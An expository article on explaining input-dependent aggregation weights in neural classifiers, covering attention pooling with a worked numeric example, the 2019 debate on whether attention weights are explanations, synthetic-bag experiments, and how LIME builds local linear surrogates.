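# Explaining input-dependent aggregation weights in neural classifiers: how LIME and other perturbation methods work, and how far they can be trusted

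## What are input-dependent aggregation weights, and why do they need explaining after the fact?

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a film review, a photograph or a scan of a tissue slide, and returns a score for each possible label. Many of these networks split the input into *items*, such as words, image patches or cells. They turn each item into a list of numbers, multiply each list by an *aggregation weight*, add up the results and classify the sum. Some designs fix these weights during training, but many compute them anew from each input. Because these *input-dependent weights* can change with every input, a user can't look up in a fixed table how much the classifier relies on a given word or patch.

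A linear classifier does have such a table. It computes

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the amount of feature i in the input, say the number of times a word occurs in a review, and the coefficients w and b stay the same for every input once training ends. If the coefficient of "dull" is −1.5, each "dull" lowers the score by 1.5, whatever the other words are. Delete the word from a review that contains it once and the score rises by exactly 1.5. The *removal effect* of an item is the model's output on the full input minus its output with that item removed. In a linear classifier it is simply wᵢxᵢ, and the effects of several removals add up. Few people could take in ten thousand coefficients at once, but there is nothing else to know about the model.

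### The general form

A classifier with input-dependent weights computes instead

f(x) = c( a₁(x)h₁(x) + a₂(x)h₂(x) + … + aₙ(x)hₙ(x) )

Here hᵢ(x) is the representation of item i, usually a vector of hundreds of numbers, aᵢ(x) is its aggregation weight, and c is the classification step, which may be one linear layer or another network. The weight is written as a function of x because the weight of one word may depend on every other word in the review.

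The commonest way to compute such weights is *attention*. The network gives each item a score sᵢ, which may be any number, and a function named softmax turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / ( exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ) )

The exponentials make every weight positive and the division makes the weights sum to one, so an item can gain weight only if others lose it.

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) applied this scheme to *multiple instance learning*, a setting where people strongly want explanations. The training data consist of bags of items, and only the bags have labels. In the basic version, a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, but the labels don't identify which ones. One of the paper's datasets held 58 images of breast tissue, each cut into 672 small patches and given a single label, malignant or benign.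 *Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) points out that tumour samples that mix healthy and cancerous cells have the same structure when only the patient has a diagnosis.

The order of the items in a bag carries no information, so the network has to give the same answer for any order. Ilse and colleagues did this in three steps: one network turns each item into a representation, an operation indifferent to order combines the representations, and a second network turns the result into a probability. Earlier systems mostly used the maximum or the plain average for the middle step, neither of which training can adjust. Ilse and colleagues put a weighted average in its place and let a small two-layer network produce the scores:

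sᵢ = wᵀ tanh(V hᵢ)

where training sets the vector w and the matrix V. This is *attention pooling*: a single weighted sum over all items, just before the classification step. It is still the standard design in the field, and Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, build on the same equations.

A classifier that scored each patch separately and then combined the scores would give the pathologist a score for every patch. Ilse and colleagues cite earlier work in which pooling the patch representations first gave better accuracy, but the final step then receives only the combined vector, so individual patches get no scores. They proposed using the attention weights instead, and researchers have disputed this use ever since.

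Other architectures use the same kind of weighted sum. In *self-attention*, the core operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, each word receives a weighted sum of vectors from the words it can attend to. The score for a pair of words is the product of a "query" vector from one and a "key" vector from the other, and the vectors being summed are called "values". *Expert gating* sums the outputs of several sub-networks, called experts. A small gating network computes each expert's weight from the input, and most of the weights are often zero. In *graph attention*, the input is a network of linked nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. Each node receives a weighted sum over its neighbours, and each weight depends on the two nodes it links.

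### Two questions about a weight, and two paths for a change

We can ask how a weight of 0.6 affects the output, and why the network computed 0.6 rather than 0.1 for this item in this input.

For transformers, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that these questions concern different parts of the model. One pair of matrices determines which words an attention unit reads from, and another pair determines what it passes on from them. The paper describes a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records all the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights held constant. For a one-layer transformer made only of attention, the output of the second run is a linear function of the words. Given the weights, the first question is therefore about as easy to answer as it is for a linear classifier, although the answer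 holds only for that input. Holding the weights constant doesn't help answer the second question, because it takes the weights as given.

The questions come together again as soon as someone changes the input. A change to an item reaches the output by two paths: through the item's own content hᵢ, and through its score, which by way of the softmax shifts the weights of all the items. For attention pooling a little calculus makes this exact. Write z for the weighted sum. If item j changes slightly, then

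change in z = aⱼ × (change in hⱼ) + aⱼ × (hⱼ − z) × (change in sⱼ)

The first term is the content path and the second is the weight path. Raising an item's score moves the weighted average towards that item's representation and away from the others. The second term is zero only if the score does not change or the item's representation already equals the average.

Removing an item also affects the output through two paths, the item's content and the weights. Much recent work on removal comes from engineers trying to shrink the "KV cache", where a language model stores a key and a value for every word it has read. The cache grows with the text, so they want to delete entries that have little effect on the output. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) distinguishes two ways to switch an entry off. A gate outside the softmax cancels the entry's value but leaves all other weights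 unchanged, so they may no longer sum to one. A gate inside the softmax removes the entry before the division, so the remaining weights grow. The outside gate closes only the content path, while the inside gate acts on both paths, as actually deleting the item does.

### A worked example

Take a bag of three items, A, B and C, whose exponentiated scores (their unnormalised attention) are 6, 3 and 1. The weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic visible, let each representation be a single number, or value: 0 for A, +2 for B and −4 for C. Let c pass the sum through unchanged, and let a sum above zero mean the positive class. The output is

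0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.2

so the bag is positive, narrowly. Now remove each item in turn and renormalise. Without A, the weights of B and C become 3/4 and 1/4, and the output is 0.5. The removal effect of A is therefore 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.30.

| Item | Weight | Value | Output without it | Removal effect | Part through its own content | Part through the other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
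| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | +2 | −0.57 | +0.77 | +0.60 | +0.17 |
| C | 0.1 | −4 | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.07 |

The items rank A, B, C by weight but B, C, A by size of removal effect. A gets the most attention but contributes nothing to the sum, and removing it has the smallest effect, which comes entirely from the change in the other items' weights. B has half of A's weight and is the only item whose removal turns the bag negative. C has a tenth of the attention but the second-largest effect. Weight and removal effect can also differ in real classifiers, and a nonlinear final step can widen the gap. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) warns that tissue patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to the prediction.

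A single formula gives all three effects:

removal effect of i = aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ) × (hᵢ − z)

For C, the formula gives 0.1/0.9 × (−4 − 0.2) = −0.47. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, derive it for attention in language models and conclude that attention alone is not enough to rank items, because an item matters only if it has noticeable weight and its value differs from the current output. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, prove an exact version for any group of items. Unlike in a linear classifier, the separate effects of removing items need not add up to the effect of removing them together. Removing A and C together leaves only B, with weight 1 and output 2, so the joint effect is 0.2 − 2 = −1.80, while the separate effects of A and C add up to only −0.77.

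The arithmetic is valid only if removing an item leaves the remaining scores and values unchanged. This condition holds for standard attention pooling because, as *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) notes, the network computes each item's representation and raw score independently of the other items. It fails after the first layer of a transformer with many layers, because by then every word's representation includes information from its neighbours. The formula then describes what happens inside one attention step, and the effect on the final output can be quite different.

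A adds nothing itself, but it takes up 60% of the weight and so shrinks the contribution of the rest. B and C alone would give 0.5, and with A present they give 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this interpretation for language models, in which the first word of a text often receives a lot of attention while its value is close to zero. Such a word is called an *attention sink*, and its weight controls how much all the other words contribute.

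Sinks are common in large models. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for them in ten models that answer questions about images. In four of these, a few image patches away from the object in question held 29% to 77% of the attention paid to the image, at the layer where the pattern was strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. The researchers then altered the keys of these patches, but not their values, so that the patches no longer attracted attention. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. Most of the freed attention had gone to a sink among the words of the prompt, which also contributes almost nothing to the output. Similarly, in one example from *VisiPruner* (2025), image sinks that had held 0.053 of the attention were removed, and sinks in the text gained 0.051. The strength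 of the weight path therefore depends on which items receive the freed weight. The three-item bag has no second sink, so B and C receive all the freed weight and the output more than doubles.

Heavily attended items with small values can still matter. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that the sink's small value vector in a language model points against the vectors of the meaningful words, so the sink suppresses them by its direction as well as by absorbing weight. Sinks can also have values of ordinary size. In the Gemma-4 models that Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested, the sink patches have such values and dominate the attention output of their layers. An item with a weight of 0.6 could play any of these roles.

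### Why access to the network does not settle the second question

Someone who owns the classifier can answer the first question by printing every weight, value and score in the example. For the second question, the printout shows only that A's score was higher than the others', which is the fact that needs explaining.

The weights are hard to explain partly because the softmax makes each one depend on every item's score, so an item's weight can change even when the item does not. If only B's score rises by 1, B's unnormalised attention goes from 3 to about 8.2, and A's weight drops from 0.60 to 0.40. An explanation of A's weight therefore has to cover B and C too, and in a tissue slide it has to cover hundreds of patches.

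The scores behind the weights are also hard to explain. In attention pooling, the whole network first turns pixels into a representation, which then passes through a tanh layer to produce a score. Each stage is nonlinear, so no fixed coefficient links a pixel to the weight of its patch. In a transformer, the queries and keys of one layer come from earlier layers with their own attention weights, and those weights need explaining too. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular word. The product of query and key is a single number, which doesn't show which properties of the two words produced it. The paper's method recovers some of these properties, but a researcher has to name the property to look for in advance.

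An answer to the first question may be worth little alone, as an example from the AI company Anthropic shows. Its researchers had traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sally" when a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Their tracing method froze the attention weights, as in the thought experiment above, and found a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. This meant that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, judged this useless as an explanation and split the attention scores themselves into contributions from pairs of features. They found attention units that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", the model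 fell back on generic aunt names. This is progress on the second question, but it needs full access to the model and much additional machinery. It also explains the scores but not the weights, because the competition between positions still has to be inspected manually.

### Explaining after the fact

Most users of a classifier cannot do this kind of work, and many have no access to the inside of the model. They turn to *post-hoc explanations*, which *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes as explanations of a model's predictions made after training. The term excludes explanations that a network produces as part of its design. Some post-hoc methods compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with small changes in each part of the input. Others remove, mask or change some items in the input and record the model's output.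 Each altered copy is called a *perturbed input*, and LIME, the best-known perturbation method, uses many of them.

The explanations discussed here are mostly *local*, meaning that they concern one prediction rather than the model's general behaviour. This restriction is hard to avoid with input-dependent weights. In a bag that contains only B and C, removing B changes the output by 4.50, compared with 0.77 in the original three-item bag. Adding a fourth item with value +10 and unnormalised attention 10 to the original three changes the sign of B's effect, to −0.55. B's value is still +2, but the average is now 5.1, so B lowers it. No single number for "the importance of B" would be right in all three bags.

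An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model relies on, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose that A is a patch full of tumour cells. A heatmap of the attention weights would highlight A and convince a pathologist, but it would wrongly suggest that A supports the positive verdict, since the output rises when A is removed. Suppose instead that B is a smudge of marker ink that happened to appear on the malignant slides during training. An explanation that pointed to the ink would be correct, even though the pathologist would find it absurd.

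The removal effects in the table are a small post-hoc explanation. Anyone who can run the classifier four times, once on the full bag and once without each item, can compute them without seeing the weights. Because the network recomputes its weights on every run, the effects include any change in the output caused by changes in the weights. They do not show why the weights changed, and even with only three items, they do not predict the effects of some joint removals, such as removing A and C together.

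## Do the weights themselves show what the classifier relies on?

Reading the weights requires the least computation of any explanation method, because the network has already computed them. There is one weight per item, so a program can use them directly to shade a text or a tissue slide. In the three-item bag above, however, the weights ranked the items in the wrong order of importance. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how often this happens in trained classifiers.

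The practice began with machine translation. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, recall that Bahdanau and colleagues, who introduced attention, plotted which source words the model attended to when producing each translated word. They add that the paired words were often translations of each other. People hope for more from the weights in medicine. Haab and colleagues mention regulators who require insight into diagnostic software, developers who need to catch its failures, and biologists who hope highlighted cells will point to disease mechanisms.

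The arithmetic partly supports reading the weights as a sign of what the classifier relies on. In attention pooling, an item with a weight close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum unless its representation is unusually large, so removing it alone usually changes little. A tiny weight is therefore fair evidence that an item doesn't matter by itself, although many such items may matter together. The dispute is mostly about whether a large weight means a large influence.

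### The experiments of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explain the output, they should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and changing them should change the output. They trained classifiers on seven text datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the networks applied a single attention step to the output of a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions so that each word's representation can include information from every other word.

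For each word, Jain and Wallace computed a gradient, with the attention weights held constant, and the change in output when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings of words by weight, gradient and deletion effect using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the weights had a mean correlation of 0.37 with the gradients and 0.30 with the deletion effects. On posts about hockey and baseball, all the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14, and no BiLSTM averaged more than 0.47 on any dataset. Irrelevant words add noise to this measure, as they acknowledged. But the same noise should have affected the correlation between gradients and deletion effects, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average.

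Jain and Wallace then kept the representations fixed and changed the weights. In one negative review, the trained network gave "waste" a high weight. They found other weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output, 0.01, and randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output nearly the same (within 0.01 for classification). The weights they found often differed by close to the maximum possible amount. The main exception was patients whom the classifier judged diabetic. A few highly indicative words probably decided those cases, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

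In the three-item bag, the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an output of 0.2, but alternative weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, or of 0, 0.7 and 0.3, give the same output. Item A can therefore receive anywhere from 0 to 90% of the attention without changing the output.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the representations that enter the attention step, regardless of how the words were processed beforehand. They removed items at the attention step and renormalised the remaining weights, as in the three-item bag. The models assigned topics to questions or star ratings to reviews, with five or ten classes. The main models attended first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, and the test removed whole sentences.

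Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and when it didn't, the two sentences tended to have similar weights. But removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of documents, even though the models typically weighted ten sentences or fewer. This may be partly because several sentences can each indicate the topic, as in a question about sport.

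Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the predicted class changed, ranking the items either by attention weight or by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. A better ranking should need fewer removals. They tested 16 models in which an encoder, the part of the network that computes the representations, mixed information between neighbouring items. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

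The same happens in the three-item bag, where the gradient with respect to an item's weight is the item's value. The gradient order is therefore B, A, C, and removing B alone turns the bag negative. The attention order starts with A, but removing A leaves the bag positive, so it takes a second removal to turn the bag negative.

### "An explanation" or "the explanation"

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked those weights separately for each input and inserted them by hand, so no trained network had produced them. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the classifier has a single output, so other weights with the same result are almost bound to exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that people offer attention as *an* explanation, not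 *the* explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

In their own experiments, they first forced all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Attention contributed too little there to need explaining, so they set both datasets aside. On the diabetes data the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. The weights stayed similar for short sentences from film reviews, but varied a good deal between runs for patients without diabetes.

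Next they took the weights the BiLSTM model had computed and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes data, this network scored 0.753 with the imposed weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. On film reviews, the scores were 0.905, 0.888 and 0.863.

Finally, instead of hand-picking alternative weights, they trained whole networks to reproduce the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. These networks matched the original F1 scores on all four remaining datasets, and their attention differed from the original by 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. A single network can therefore produce alternative weights for every input, but they are less extreme than the hand-picked ones. The simple network also mostly performed poorly when guided by these weights, and its score on film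 reviews fell to 0.700.

Jain and Wallace's alternative weights show that the same prediction can come with different heatmaps, but not that the classifier ignored the words its own weights favoured. The simple network shows that trained weights carry information about which words help with the task, but a word can help in general without this classifier having relied on it for this review. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their results should concern anyone who wants one faithful account from attention. Serrano and Smith's removal experiments come closest to measuring reliance, and their results were mixed.

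A later defence, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), has a similar gap. It ranked representations by attention weight and measured how much information those at each rank carried about the output. With a BiLSTM and the tanh scoring network used in attention pooling, higher-ranked representations carried more, but the order became unreliable where weights were close together. The measurement combines a whole test set, so the ranking could still mislead on any single input.

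Bastings and Filippova asked what the explanation is for and who will read it. The aim in most papers in this debate was to find the words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied reader was a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. They argued that gradients and removal suit this purpose better because they reflect the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Convenience is a weak reason to use attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. And if researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients, they might as well use the gradients. Bastings and Filippova accepted that attention can help other readers with other aims. They also cited work showing that developers can train a model so that its attention weights hide what the model relies on.

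The evidence on both sides is limited because most of these experiments used text classifiers, which often do nearly as well with random attention weights, whereas translation systems get much worse with uniform ones. Attention might explain more in models whose performance depends on it more. But Bastings and Filippova point out that even in translation, gradient-based methods paired up words better than attention did.

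### Bags with known key items

None of these experiments had an independent record of which words mattered. Haab and colleagues constructed their own data, so they knew which items mattered. Each bag held 250 items of one type: random points in four dimensions, images of handwritten digits, or single cells from breast tumours, each described by 27 protein measurements. They used three rules for labelling a bag positive. The first required at least one key item, such as a 3 among other digits. The second required two kinds of key item, such as 3s and 9s, and the third required exactly one of the two kinds. The networks used attention pooling and were trained with labels for the bags but not for the items.

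Haab and colleagues scored the attention by the probability that a random key item has a higher weight than a random unimportant item in the same setting, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For each task, they searched many network configurations, kept the five most accurate on validation data, as a developer without item labels would, and trained each of the five 100 times from different random starting points. They called a configuration bad if at least 10% of its runs scored below 0.65.

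| Data and rule | Mean score | Bad configurations | Correlation of score with accuracy | Poor explanations: one model | Poor explanations: average of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, at least one | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Points, both kinds | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 0.50 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Points, exactly one kind | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.65 | 42.3% | 0% |
| Digits, at least one | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | −0.03 | 1.3% | 0% |
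| Digits, both kinds | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | −0.01 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits, exactly one kind | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.12 | 11.3% | 0% |
| Cells, at least one | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 6.0% | 0% |
| Cells, both kinds | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.07 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Cells, exactly one kind | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0.04 | 10.7% | 0% |

Key items usually got more attention than unimportant ones. But a score of 0.75 means that an unimportant item outranks a key item in one pair out of four, and 22 of the 45 configurations were bad. These failures were also hard to detect from accuracy, which had almost no correlation with the quality of the attention on seven of the nine tasks. (The plain zeros stand for tasks on which every network classified perfectly, so accuracy didn't vary.) Among the most accurate runs of a single configuration on the digits, the attention scores differed by as much as 0.83. The worst of these runs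 can't have scored above 0.17, so it gave key items less attention than unimportant ones in most pairs.

Averaging the attention of 20 networks from different configurations, shown in the last column of the table, removed the poor explanations on seven tasks. Averaging 20 runs of one configuration removed them on six and left 32% on the hardest task, the points with both kinds. Haab and colleagues concluded that attention is worth keeping but researchers should verify any pattern it highlights.

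The average is an improvement for a biologist looking for important cells. It is less useful to a hospital that runs one network and wants to know why that network classified a slide as malignant, because the average describes what 20 networks tend to attend to. The test bags also contained many key items, roughly half of a typical positive bag. The findings held for other proportions but not for extremely low ones, and the proportion in a slide with a very small tumour may be nearly that low.

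### Why large weights and large influence come apart

Softmax weights are never negative, so a heatmap shows evidence for and against a prediction in the same colour. The classifier also computes one set of weights and uses it for every class, so the heatmap for "malignant" is identical to the one for "benign". In a sentiment-classification example from Lopardo and colleagues, attention highlights the word "questionable", as other methods do, but can't show that the word counts towards a negative verdict. Readers usually guess the sign, which makes the heatmap more plausible but no more faithful.

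The weights also leave out the content they multiply, as with item A. Lopardo and colleagues note that even an item with a sizeable value can end up like A if the final layer cancels that value. Conversely, a network can spread its attention evenly and carry the signal in the representations instead. In the failed runs that Haab and colleagues plotted, attention was nearly uniform over most of the data, except for a small group of items that were not always key items. Lopardo and colleagues also describe theoretical work on transformers trained to recognise correctly nested brackets, where one layer's attention could be almost random while accuracy stayed high. Serrano and Smith's gradients probably did better than the weights because the gradient with respect to a weight depends on the content that the weight multiplies.

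Deep networks also mix the items before applying the weights, so the weight at the position of "dull" applies to a vector that may describe half the review. This mixing made a large difference in the 2019 experiments. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between weights and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews and from about 0.42 to 0.81 on summaries of patients with anaemia. Serrano and Smith found that models with a recurrent encoder often kept their decision until most of the words were removed. Models without any encoder changed their decision much sooner, and their attention weights ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better.

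Standard attention pooling keeps the items in a bag separate, so mixing can't explain the failures in Haab and colleagues' bags. On a tissue slide, too, its weights refer to the patches they are drawn on, but they still lack a sign and don't account for content. Transformer weights have both of these problems, and transformers also mix information between words. They also compute many sets of weights, in parallel units called heads and in successive layers, which have to be combined to give one number per word. Lopardo and colleagues show that averaging over heads can produce a very different explanation from taking the maximum.

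### The position in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly treats attention as one part of an explanation. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, argue that an explanation of a transformer should use attention, its central mechanism, but accept that the weights alone do not determine the output. They compared explanation methods on versions of BERT, a text transformer, trained to classify film reviews and news. Each method ranked the words. The researchers then masked the top-ranked words and measured how far the model's output for its predicted class fell, with a larger fall indicating a better ranking.

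On long film reviews, a random ranking scored 0.039, attention from the position that feeds the classifier scored 0.133, and SHAP, a perturbation method that masks many combinations of words, scored 0.178. Multiplying the same attention weights by their gradients raised their score to 0.236. On news articles, SHAP scored highest at 0.163, followed by attention with gradients at 0.144, attention alone at 0.087 and the random ranking at 0.020. The test may favour SHAP because both work by masking words. But attention with gradients doesn't mask anything, and it still did much better than attention alone. The gradient is specific to a class and reflects what later layers do with each item, so it supplies much of the information that the weights lack.

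Eggen and colleagues also found that in the early layers of an image transformer, sensitivity to a concept such as "striped" varied strongly between image patches. In deep layers it was much more even. They suspect that attention had by then mixed information about the stripes into patches that show none.

Gradients and removal effects are not ground truth either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that give each feature a share of the prediction, argue that all of these methods rest on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This makes Jain and Wallace's correlation test look weaker, because attention could disagree with gradients without being wrong. Serrano and Smith's test of whether decisions change and Haab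 and colleagues' test against known key items don't depend on agreement between methods, so they remain better evidence that a large weight is a clue to be checked. Checking it by perturbation also requires an assumption about which altered copies of the input count as close to the original.

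## How does LIME produce an explanation?

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear model to the outputs. It uses a formula to decide which copies count as close to the original. The linear model has a fixed coefficient for each item, unlike a classifier with input-dependent weights, but the coefficients describe the classifier only around that one input. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works the same way on an attention network and a decision tree.

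### The procedure

Suppose a classifier has judged the review "I hate this movie", an example from the official LIME repository.

1. LIME splits the input into items that a person can recognise, here the four words. The classifier may convert words into long vectors internally, but the explanation mentions only the words.
2. It creates perturbed inputs by removing random sets of items, such as "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate". A list of ones and zeros records which items remain, so "I hate movie" becomes 1, 1, 0, 1.
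3. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of the class that the user wants explained.
4. It gives each copy a *sample weight* between 0 and 1, which is higher for copies that resemble the original more closely. The function that computes this weight is the kernel. Sample weights are unrelated to the aggregation weights inside the classifier.
5. It selects a limited number of items and fits a linear surrogate that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros. Copies with higher sample weights have more influence on the fit.
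6. It reports the surrogate's coefficients. A positive coefficient counts as support for the class and a negative one as evidence against it.

If only "hate" matters around this review, its coefficient should be large and the others close to zero. Users can read each coefficient as a predicted change in probability. In another example from the repository, a classifier gives a message a 0.58 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11 towards that class. Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.33.

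LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, so its explanations show whether a feature counts for or against a particular class, which an attention heatmap does not. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to an image network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, with probabilities of 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. LIME highlighted different parts of the picture for each class. It highlighted the fretboard for electric guitar, which makes the mistake understandable.

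LIME also explained a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the top words in the explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the explanation revealed a real flaw in the data even though it looked absurd.

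### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the surrogate that minimises a sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The first term is a weighted squared error,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

where the sum covers all the perturbed inputs, and the kernel is

πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

The symbols have these meanings:

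- f(z) is the classifier's probability for the chosen class on the perturbed input z.
- z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which items z still contains.
- g is a candidate surrogate and G is the set of surrogates allowed. Here they are linear, so g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d for d items. (The paper's formula omits the constant w₀, but the official code includes it.)
- πₓ(z) is the sample weight of z.
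- D(x, z) is the distance between the original and the copy, and σ is the *kernel width*. A small σ makes the sample weight fall quickly with distance, while a very large σ gives all copies nearly the same weight.
- Ω(g) is the complexity penalty. For linear surrogates it is zero if at most K coefficients differ from zero, and infinite otherwise, so it simply limits the explanation to K items.
- ξ(x) is the resulting explanation.

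Finding the best K items exactly would take too long when there are many to choose from. Ribeiro and colleagues approximated the selection with Lasso, a form of regression that can set coefficients to exactly zero. Lasso picks K items, and a weighted least-squares fit then computes their coefficients. According to the LIME package reference, the official code instead adds items one at a time by default if the user asks for six or fewer. For longer explanations, it fits all the items and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

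The framework also allows other surrogates, such as decision trees. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) observes that people who modify LIME have focused mostly on the choice of surrogate. The surrogate has to be simple enough to read but flexible enough to follow the classifier near the input, and a linear one may not be flexible enough. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that some behaviour can't be expressed in the chosen items at all. For example, a list of important patches can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

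### Text, images and tables

The official package implements these steps differently for each kind of data. Its default settings are:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A distinct word | A superpixel | A column's value lying in a certain range |
| Perturbed input | Some words deleted | Some superpixels filled with their average colour | New values drawn for every column |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
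| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 0.25 (written as 25 in the code) | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Items in the explanation | Up to 10 | Top 5 positive ones displayed | Up to 10 |

In all three cases the surrogate is fitted by ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty constant is 1, which is too small to matter much with thousands of samples unless the kernel is very narrow. The code also puts a 2 in the kernel's denominator, giving exp(−D²/(2σ²)).

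*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how LIME's default version removes words from a text. For each copy of the text, LIME randomly picks how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then randomly picks which ones. Of 5,000 copies of a text with 100 distinct words, about 50 are missing exactly one distinct word and about 50 are empty. Removing a word removes all its occurrences.

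The sample weight then depends only on the share t of distinct words that were removed:

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2σ²) )

At the default width, a copy that has lost half its words has a sample weight of 0.50, and one that has lost 90% has a weight of 0.02. A user can also treat each word position as a separate item, and the code then replaces removed words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them. The package reference recommends this option only for classifiers that use word order, but these include almost all current text networks.

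For images, LIME perturbs superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, found by default with the quickshift algorithm. It randomly keeps each superpixel or fills it with its average colour, with equal probability (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). The 2016 paper greyed patches out instead. Filling a nearly uniform patch with its average colour hardly changes it, so its coefficient can be close to zero even if the classifier depends on it.

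The coin tosses also have a large effect on what "local" means. In an image with 100 superpixels, almost every copy is missing between 40 and 60 of them, and the sample weights of these copies range only from about 0.34 to 0.67. LIME practically never draws a copy that is missing fewer than ten. The surrogate therefore describes how the classifier responds to images missing about half their superpixels, and the kernel can do little to change this because it only reweights the copies LIME has drawn. Sarpong and Commey accordingly treat the distribution of perturbed inputs as the choice that defines LIME's neighbourhood.

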